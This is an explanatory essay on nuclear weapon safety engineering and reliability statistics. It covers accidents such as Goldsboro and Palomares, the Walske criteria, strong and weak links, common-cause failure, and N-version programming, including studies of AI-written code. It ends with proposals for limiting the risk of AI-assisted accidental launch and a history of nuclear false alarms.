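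The bomb on the parachute was the worrying one, because a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft is subjected to much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, and its safety devices could not distinguish the two. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, wrote about the accident in a 1969 memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb", which the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained decades later. According to the memo, the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a ready/safe switch that the crew controls from the aircraft, was still on "safe" and kept the firing signal from the explosives.

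Jones did not trust the switch, which he called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". In many bombs of the time, a small motor turned this switch when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, but a loose wire in a crash could supply the same voltage. Weaver recounts that investigators had already found weapons flying with the switch enabled because of a short circuit or a human mistake.

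How close the bomb came to exploding is still disputed. Jones wrote the memo to correct a popular account of the accident, which had overstated the bomb's yield among other errors, but the history blog Restricted Data (2013) points out that he agreed with the account's main claim. The government, however, repeatedly denied that safety flaws had ever put American lives at risk. A Guardian report, quoted in Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, contrasted those denials with the memo. Air Force and Pentagon spokesmen in those years called an accidental nuclear explosion essentially impossible.

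The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), which published a Sandia report on both bombs, explains that they were set to "safe", but the forces of the crash started mechanical steps that normally need a person. The impact put the bomb that broke apart in the "armed" setting. Boing Boing (2014), following an early version of the Archive's summary, reported that this bomb could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts. The revised summary names the parachute bomb as the one that came closest to detonating.

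One of the four layers held, as a layered design intends, but the fall itself defeated the other three. This was a common-cause failure, so those three did not provide independent protection. The impact also moved the arming switch to "armed" in one of the two bombs. The odds of a detonation are unknown, but Jones had good grounds for thinking them uncomfortably high. Stevens adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response, and it was on its way to the Air Force when the aircraft crashed. The Air Force took bombs of this type off alert until it had fitted the change.

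### The numbers in the Walske letter

Two later crashes forced a wider change. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs exploded when they hit the ground. Two years later fire destroyed all four bombs in the crash near Thule. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both spread radioactive material widely. Wolfgang notes that until then contamination had never spread beyond the military base involved. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of Spanish soil and vegetation, and 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris from Greenland.

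On 14 March 1968, less than two months after Thule, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission a letter setting numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. Earlier estimates had been impossible to compare because they differed in whether they covered one weapon or the whole stockpile, and a year or a lifetime. Some also made a weapon look safer by factoring in how rarely aircraft crash.

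The Walske criteria limit the probability that malfunctioning components will cause a premature nuclear detonation. They apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which for a missile warhead was the acceleration of launch, and while it receives only specified inputs, such as monitoring signals.

- In normal storage and operational environments, the probability must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime.
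- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000 per weapon for each exposure or accident.

A normal environment is one in which the military expects the weapon to stay fully reliable, unlike an abnormal one, such as a fire or a crash. A further requirement from April 1968, one-point safety, covers the conventional explosive that squeezes the core. If that explosive detonates from any single point, as it might when a bomb hits the ground, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design itself must meet this limit without help from a safety device.

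The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that accidents are rare. The United States counts 32 accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had exposed four weapons that only just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 8,000. No count of crashes could confirm such a low probability for a real weapon, though. Walske also predicted in his letter that the new standards would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop.

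### Burned circuit boards

Sandia set up a new safety department in 1968, and its engineers began by checking weapon designers' assumptions. The designers had expected that a fire would melt the soldered joints and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. According to Plummer and Greenwood, these assumptions had no technical basis.

The engineers heated and crushed wires, switches and circuit boards and found that insulation can char into a conductor. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impact could force switches closed. They collected the damaged parts in what Weaver calls a "burned board room", where they used them to brief managers and visiting officials. By 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing. After one set of tests, Sandia's managers urged the government to halt production of a warhead and recall the handful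 already delivered. The engineers then added fuses to the design.

The engineers also had no hope of finding every possible path to a detonation. The department used the fastest scientific computer at Sandia to analyse the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, an unclassified stand-in for a weapon, and found far too many failure paths to check. The engineers therefore decided to design a small part of the weapon to behave in one known way in a fire, and then test whether it did, rather than try to predict how the whole weapon would behave.

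In 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five bombs to extreme cold and intense heat together. The designers had not planned for that combination, and they could not anticipate every combination an accident might produce.

### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability

The result, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, rests on three principles and a supporting one.

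Isolation means putting the parts needed for detonation, such as the detonators and their firing circuits, behind barriers that keep out electricity and other energy. A barrier that never let energy through would also prevent intended use, so it includes a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch built to stay safe in an accident.

Under the principle of incompatibility, a strong link opens only to a signal pattern that accidents do not produce. The old switches responded to 28 volts of direct current, which is plentiful in a crashing bomber. A common design uses a pattern of 24 steps, each with two possibilities, which makes about 16.8 million combinations. Electrical noise in a crash does not produce all patterns with equal probability, so designers also check that each pattern doesn't resemble natural signals. Most strong links lock after one wrong step. The aircraft or missile supplies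 the pattern, which is not stored in the weapon. Unlike a PAL code, the pattern does not have to be secret, because it protects against accidents by being improbable.

Every barrier fails under some conditions, usually in a fire, so designers follow the principle of inoperability: the weapon must become permanently unable to fire before its barriers fail. They include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to fire and that fails early. This is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, made with a material that melts at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the barrier and the weak link to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar, which would melt long before the lock softened.

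The race between the two parts is reliable only if both are exposed to the same fire, so designers try to put them side by side. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that first-generation designs did not always achieve this.

The supporting principle is independence. Nobody can build and test a single switch to a one-in-a-million standard, because the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts. Designers instead combine two subsystems that each fail no more than once in a thousand times, and multiply:

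- two subsystems, for accidents: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million
- three subsystems, for normal conditions: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

The two strong links in a weapon usually work in different ways, to keep one event from defeating both, as the fall at Goldsboro defeated three mechanisms. In many designs, one responds to a deliberate human signal and the other to the weapon's flight. The links are still never fully independent, because they share a small space and often a single weak link.

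In Wolfgang's example, a truck carrying a weapon hits a power line, and the electricity gets past the ordinary safety switch. The two strong links still hold, which leaves the chance of a detonation at about one in a million. The truck then burns, and the strong links may eventually fail, but the weak link fails before they do.

In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) calls the aim "assured safety", meaning that the weapon should stay safe in any accident, including those its designers never thought of. The devices can offer this because they are passive. The capacitor melts in a fire without power, an alarm or anyone to notice the fire, so it works even if the crew is dead. The designers decided years earlier how it would respond, and had time to test it. It also helps that a nuclear weapon has an easy safe state, the condition a system falls back to when something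 is wrong, because an unarmed weapon can lie in a field until someone collects it.

Strong and weak links do not stop the conventional explosive from going off and scattering plutonium, as it did at Palomares. To prevent this, the laboratories developed explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. These have about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead of the same power has to be bigger and heavier.

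### Why the changes took decades

The armed services feared that added switches would produce duds. When Peurifoy's team proposed its sensing switches for an Army missile in 1958, the Army objected that they might interfere with its own equipment as the warhead re-entered the atmosphere. The engineers turned the sensors round so that they responded to the launch instead. The Army still never accepted the need for the switches, which were installed because the Air Force's safety group backed them.

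The objection was reasonable. Stevens describes an early mechanical safety device that the Livermore laboratory designed for a Navy warhead. The device worked in development tests in ordinary air, but inside the sealed, oxygen-free warhead its sliding metal surfaces needed more force than the spring motor could supply. The failure led to an expensive retrofit, and the Navy was slow to forgive it.

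Money and pride caused further delay. Sandia had described strong and weak links in an internal paper by 1970, but the first bomb to use them entered service only in 1977. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission's military division proposing to retire or refit seven types of aircraft-delivered weapon and replace four others within a decade. Until then, Fowler wanted them kept off quick-reaction alert except where national security absolutely required it. Some people at Sandia had opposed any such programme, arguing that it would imply the laboratory's earlier work was flawed and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway.

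The Pentagon responded with several years of studies, which Stevens regards mostly as delay. Its senior nuclear official, Don Cotter, had promoted sensing switches and PALs while working at Sandia, yet he reportedly reacted furiously to the burned boards.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel of outside experts for the House Armed Services Committee, cited an earlier presidential task group that had found it "distressing" that modifications began only in 1984, when the technical means had been known since 1973. The panel blamed priorities, since official policy asked for as much safety as operational requirements allowed and limited budgets went first to new weapons. In 1990 only half the stockpile had the new devices. In 1998 the oldest weapons still had none, partly because there was no room inside them, though Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern American weapons followed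 the principles.

Weapons fitted with these devices did not always use them. The first bomb to carry them was deployed at NATO bases on ageing F-4 fighters, which could not send the special pattern in flight. Stevens recommended that the ground crew send it as late as possible before take-off, but the Air Force chose to bypass the device altogether. The bombs therefore stood on alert in peacetime with one of their two main safety features disabled. A passive device needs no human judgement during an accident, but it protects the weapon only if people have decided beforehand to leave it in operation.

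## How can anyone show that a failure is as rare as one in a million?

The Walske criteria allow at most one nuclear detonation in a million accidents, and no laboratory can stage a million accidents. Sandia instead multiplied the failure rates of two subsystems that each fail no more than once in a thousand times. The multiplication is correct if the two subsystems fail independently, which is difficult to show for warheads and harder for software.

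### What a clean record proves

Suppose a part fails with probability *p* each time someone tests it. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−pn). If that chance is under 5%, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, so a tester who sees one can rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. The borderline is easy to find:

- e^(−pn) = 0.05
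- pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure let a tester say with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in a thousand times. Showing that it fails less than once in a million times takes three million tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Wolfgang's estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, already more than the factories would ever build, is therefore too low. Testing 100,000 parts without a failure would only show that the part fails less than about 3 times in 100,000.

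Real accidents are much weaker evidence. None of the 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980 caused a nuclear explosion, which by the same rule shows only that the chance per accident was below about 9%. Even that limit is too favourable, because in several of those accidents the nuclear core was not in the bomb. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared this kind of reassurance to surviving the first shot at Russian roulette.

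Testing two subsystems 3,000 times each takes 6,000 tests instead of three million, but the saving depends on the assumption that nothing makes both fail together.

### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards can fail together if they share a design, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a location. At Goldsboro a single fall defeated three mechanisms. Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which divides each part's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, β, that affect the whole group at once. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes it as the most basic model of common-cause failure, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every part in the group.

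Take two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.001, and suppose that 5% of the failures are shared.

- Both fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Both fail separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- Total: about 0.000051, or 1 in 19,600

That is about fifty times worse than one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the first line. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind reduces the second line almost to zero but does not change the first.

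| Safeguards | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 19,600 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The 5% is an illustration. Engineers in industrial plants estimate β by scoring a design against a checklist of defences, such as physical separation, and this method tends to give cautious estimates. Sandia reduces β by making its two strong links work in different ways, but Weaver warns that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

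For the pair to come within a factor of two of one in a million, β can be no more than about 0.1%, meaning that about one in a thousand of a safeguard's failures is shared with the other. To confirm that by counting, a tester would need, by the rule of three, to see one safeguard fail 3,000 times without the other failing at the same time. Since the safeguard fails once in a thousand tests, that takes three million tests, the same number that multiplying the two failure rates was meant to avoid. The case for independence therefore has to come from an argument about causes.

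### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Copying a program gives no protection against a mistake in it, because every copy has the same mistake. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write their own versions of a program and the computer runs them all and uses the majority's result. Aircraft and railways soon used the idea. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

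The approach assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

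Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

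About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also had several faults that appeared in others.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it involved. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged the experiment's limits. The longest program had only 1,004 lines, and they did not know whether the result would extend to other problems. They did not claim that voting was useless, but concluded that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and that designers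 should hold off using it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers learned from different textbooks, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program has a 10% chance of getting a hard one wrong but never misses an easy one. Each program then fails once in a thousand inputs. Two programs written in isolation fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times more often than the one in a million you would get by multiplying their failure rates.

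N-version programming was too expensive to be common until AI made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. One mistake recurred across companies and languages. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, the programs drew the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than necessary.

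Ron and colleagues still judge voting worthwhile. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, across every possible trio. But one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting protects very well against one bad program but much less well against a shared mistake, because two programs that make the same mistake outvote the third. The worst trios still failed on 419 cases.

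In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of that ideal. Mixing models helped far more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but the benefit of voting depends on how many of those mistakes they share, and training on much the same text is an obvious cause of shared mistakes.

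### A million years of testing

If separate versions cannot be assumed to fail independently, the remaining option is to test the finished software until the results show that failures are rare enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long that would take for a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would have to run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still be very weak evidence of the true failure rate.

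A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering one over 30 years. They also offer a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no opinion about a program. If it has run for some number of hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By this rule, someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first need to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

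Fixing bugs makes it faster to show that failures are rare, but only at first. Testing finds the frequent bugs early and leaves those that rarely appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free running time has to restart after each repair.

Voting among several versions does not shorten the test either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, any two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If two actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers who ran the system for a century (about 876,000 hours) would have a better than 90% chance of never seeing a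 joint failure, and might then report the system as more than 300 times safer than it is. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but can never establish it at such low failure rates.

Software that rarely receives input is an exception, because the testing it needs depends on the number of inputs it has to handle, not the time that passes. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if software receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, it could be tested to the standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions in 16 days. A program that checks launch codes is closer to that case than a flight computer or a car's driving software, which takes in new data many times a second. The testers would still have to know the right answer to every test, and the tests would have to resemble real requests, but nobody knows exactly what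 those would look like in a nuclear crisis.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their basic argument after two decades and found it still valid. Cheaper computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the expected results used to judge the tests were right. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Meanwhile, reliability requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a planned British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

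### Arguing from the design

Sandia's safety engineers decided that accidents were too few and too varied for statistics, and relied instead on the weak link melting before the strong links fail. A modest number of furnace tests can support this claim about two temperatures, because temperature is a single scale and the links are unlikely to behave unexpectedly between the temperatures tested. According to Weaver, the weapon laboratories now build computer models of single parts, subsystems and whole weapons, and calibrate them with physical tests.

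Littlewood and Strigini explain that an engineer can build a bridge to carry more than its expected load because heavier loads are predictably worse. Software rarely offers such a scale, since a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an unremarkable combination of values. A mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, which no amount of testing can do, but it cannot establish that the specification describes the real world. A team's good record helps less than one might expect. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion who has seen the team succeed on ten projects out of ten should put the chance that the next one succeeds at 11 in 12.

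One response is to design a system so that nobody has to know exactly how rarely it fails. *Design for Validation*, a paper written after the Airbus A320 brought flight-critical software into civil aviation, recommends designs whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot measure accurately. With Gothenburg's red signals, engineers do not need to know how often the two programs disagree, as long as trains stop when they do. But if both programs make the same mistake, the signal stays green, so the design still relies on shared mistakes being rare.

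A design argument can rest on a wrong assumption. Engineers once expected a fire to break a circuit, but their successors found otherwise when they burned the boards. A claim about a weapon therefore needs both the probability of failure and the confidence that the reasoning behind it is right. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and an engineer is 90% sure that they are independent but gives a 10% chance that 5% of their failures are shared. The probability that both fail is then about 6 in a million, and most of that comes from the 10% chance of shared failures.

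Some safety practitioners conclude that probabilities for design faults are worse than useless, because they waste effort and tempt engineers to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, and in 2011 they said they would now put more weight on confidence of this kind. They are right that choosing between two sets of good practices means judging which leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. But the critics are right that when nobody can check a figure, people are tempted to adjust the assumptions until it comes out well. A figure is most useful when it shows which assumption matters most, as β does in the table above.

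### A ceiling on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies propose that states set such a figure for nuclear launch. The paper came out about three weeks after Biden and Xi affirmed human control in Lima. It argues that a promise to keep a person in charge does not show how likely an accidental launch is, including one ordered on false information. States would agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, then turn that goal into a measurable ceiling, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year, which each state could meet in its own way.

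The model is nuclear power regulation. American regulators once prescribed particular safety features without asking how likely each accident was. A 1975 study estimated the odds of reactor accidents, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 strengthened the case for such estimates. Regulators then moved towards specifying the results that safety measures had to achieve. In 1986 they adopted the benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of running a reactor. The regulator explains the focus on results with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but who may use a ripcord or an automatic device to open it.

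To find out whether a system meets the ceiling, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows one initial fault through every safeguard that might stop it. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI model in the warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Other systems may correct the data automatically, and if they don't, officers may catch the error when they check the source. If both fail, the false report goes forward and shapes the advice on whether to strike. With invented numbers, the tree might run:

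- AI reports a false attack: 0.1 a year
- automatic checks miss it: 0.01
- officers miss it: 0.01
- leaders act on it: 0.1
- total: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in a million a year

That is ten times the ceiling, so the state would have to remove the AI from that task or strengthen a safeguard. But the third line assumes that officers judge the data afresh. If they trust reports that have passed the automatic checks, and so miss half the errors that reach them, the total rises to 1 in 20,000 a year, or 500 times the ceiling. Saltini and Pan warn that operators may trust an AI system too much, but their example would still need an estimate of how much.

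Supporters of calculating failure probabilities accept that the method handles human behaviour, organisations and safety culture badly. For this reason American reactor regulators kept defence in depth, and some fixed requirements, alongside their calculations. The objection is even stronger for a nuclear launch. Reactor operators can practise for known emergencies, and regulators can study thousands of ordinary shutdowns, but there is no comparable record of leaders deciding whether to believe a warning of nuclear attack. The record since 1945 cannot fill this gap, because by the rule of three, 81 years without an accidental or unauthorised detonation show only that the yearly risk is below about 1 in 27.

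The level of the ceiling also needs to be justified, and an earlier limit was justified badly. In the 1950s the Army set limits, including 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb, that treated nuclear accidents like natural disasters. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford professor Hellman worked backwards from that figure and from the roughly 500 Americans killed by natural disasters each year. He found that the limit made sense only if one bomb killed 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. For an all-out war that killed 100 million Americans, the same method gave a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year. Saltini and Pan's suggested ceiling is 50 times stricter, though it covers only one route to such a war. If nine nuclear-armed states each just met it, the chance of such a launch somewhere in the next century would be about 1 in 11,000.

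Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest achievable figure is still too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. The broad goal is easier to check than the ceiling because it only requires knowing whether AI increases the risk. If a new AI tool doubles the rate of false reports and changes nothing else, it doubles the risk along that path, whatever the other numbers in the tree are. The probabilities on the human branches are still the hardest to estimate, and the best evidence for them is what officers did during the few false alarms that have occurred.

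## How well have the nuclear safeguards worked in practice?

As far as anyone outside government knows, no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and no crew has launched one without authority or on a false warning. Lesser failures are common. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, and Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, lists several lapses since 2005. The Air Force shipped parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan by mistake, a control centre lost its link to 50 missiles, and missile crews cheated in their certification tests.

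False warnings of attack have come closer to causing a nuclear war than any of these lapses. Codes and second officers offer little protection against false warnings, so the United States relies mainly on a rule about sensors.

### The dual-sensor rule

Under the rule, infrared satellites and ground radars must both detect an incoming missile before the country retaliates. The military calls this dual phenomenology, according to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026). The two kinds of sensor have different weaknesses. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared satellite would have detected nothing unusual, but the United States had none in regular service yet.

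The rule gives strong protection if the errors are unrelated. Suppose that satellites and radars each produce a false report of attack twice a year, and that each report stands for ten minutes before someone corrects it. For two reports to overlap, one must begin within ten minutes of the other, before or after, which is a window of 20 minutes:

- 2 × 2 × (20 ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year) ≈ 0.00015 overlaps a year, or one in about 6,600 years

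If one false report in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, both would report the same false attack about once in fifty years.

Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, warned in 1987 that adding too many sensors could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely. According to Hayes's summary, Carter thought that two sensors were very unlikely to be wrong at the same moment, but that conflicting readings were normal because the sensors were too imprecise to agree even on a real event. Officers would then have to decide which reading to believe.

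An American military instruction from 2011, released under freedom of information law, sets out some of the rules for missile warnings. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) notes that newer rules may have replaced it. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", only traded off against the chance of missing a real launch. Commanders accepted more false reports of short-range missiles in a war zone in exchange for speed, but wanted almost no false reports of attacks on the United States. Operators of the war-zone system had to take two separate actions to release a warning in peacetime, but a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis. The rule therefore let commanders drop a precaution against false reports when such reports are most dangerous.

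### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that officers checked the raw satellite data, called the radar stations and found no missiles. They cancelled the alert after about six minutes.

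Officials told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Pentagon later built a separate training facility to prevent a repeat. The National Security Archive calls the press version a distortion. Staff were testing the computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. If so, the separate facility removed one route by which a simulation could reach the live screens, but may not have removed the fault itself.

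The best-known story about the November alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, another future defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report first 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. An alarm on 3 June 1980 came in the early morning, and the number of missiles reported also jumped.

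A failed computer chip caused the June alarm. NORAD's computers regularly sent the other command centres messages giving the number of missiles launched, which was normally 000. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200. Because routine messages and attack warnings used the same format, a single wrong digit could produce a false warning. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The displays at different command posts disagreed and the sensors showed no missiles, so officers did not escalate further.

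NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and three days later they produced another false warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines a second time. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that they could not make it fail again in tests.

In both American cases the fault was in the computers between the sensors and the commanders. The false picture came from those computers, so the screens would not have shown the satellite and radar disagreeing. The dual-sensor rule worked because officers could check the sensors without going through the faulty computers.

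In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the bunker from which the Soviet Union monitored its new warning satellites. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and sunlit clouds would cause fewer false alarms. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the system reported five missiles. Petrov had no second source to confirm the report. It passed the prescribed checks, and regulations required him to forward it, according to the German research institute bidt. He refused, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

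Petrov was right, but his reasoning depended on the size of the reported attack. The same reasoning would have given the wrong answer in November 1979, when the screens falsely showed a full-scale strike. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles. The Soviet Union later put satellites into a different orbit to get a second angle on the American missile fields. That guards against glare but not against every error that satellites share.

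On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. To the crews, its flight resembled that of an American submarine missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden writes that Russia was for a few moments "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. That seems too strong, because he also argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown no attack coming from the American missile fields, which Russian satellites were watching.

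The United States had a similar scare on 14 March 1980. Missiles went up from a site in the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, which was not unusual, but one projected track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that officers had convened a formal conference to assess the threat. In cases like these, a second sensor can only confirm that something is flying, so officers still have to work out whose missile it is and where it is going.

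### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

On 29 August 2007 an Air Force crew at Minot, in North Dakota, loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without realising that they carried nuclear warheads. The aircraft flew them to Barksdale in Louisiana the next day. The missiles stayed on the aircraft for 36 hours without the required protection, and nobody reported them missing.

Several checks failed to catch the mistake. Nuclear and ordinary missiles shared a storage site, and staff had not labelled the trailer properly. A late schedule change confused the people choosing which missiles to move. The handling crews did not follow the checklist for confirming that the missiles were unarmed, and security staff did not check them on the way out. The aircraft's crew chief signed for them without looking, and the radar navigator inspected only one missile, which was not nuclear.

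Suppose four crews check in turn, and each working alone would miss a live warhead once in 100 times. If the crews worked independently, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. But if each later crew trusted the one before it, and so missed half of the errors that reached it, all four would miss it once in 800 times (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Investigators described a "chain reaction" of failures in leadership and supervision, which fits the second case far better.

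The Air Force responded by banning storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in the same place, and it put its bombers and missiles under a single new command. Separate storage is the stronger remedy because it prevents the mix-up even if every later check fails.

### Estimating the odds from the record

By the rule of three, 81 years without a disaster show only, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below about 1 in 27. They barely help to distinguish between lower figures. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 equally likely should now be about 69% confident in the lower figure.

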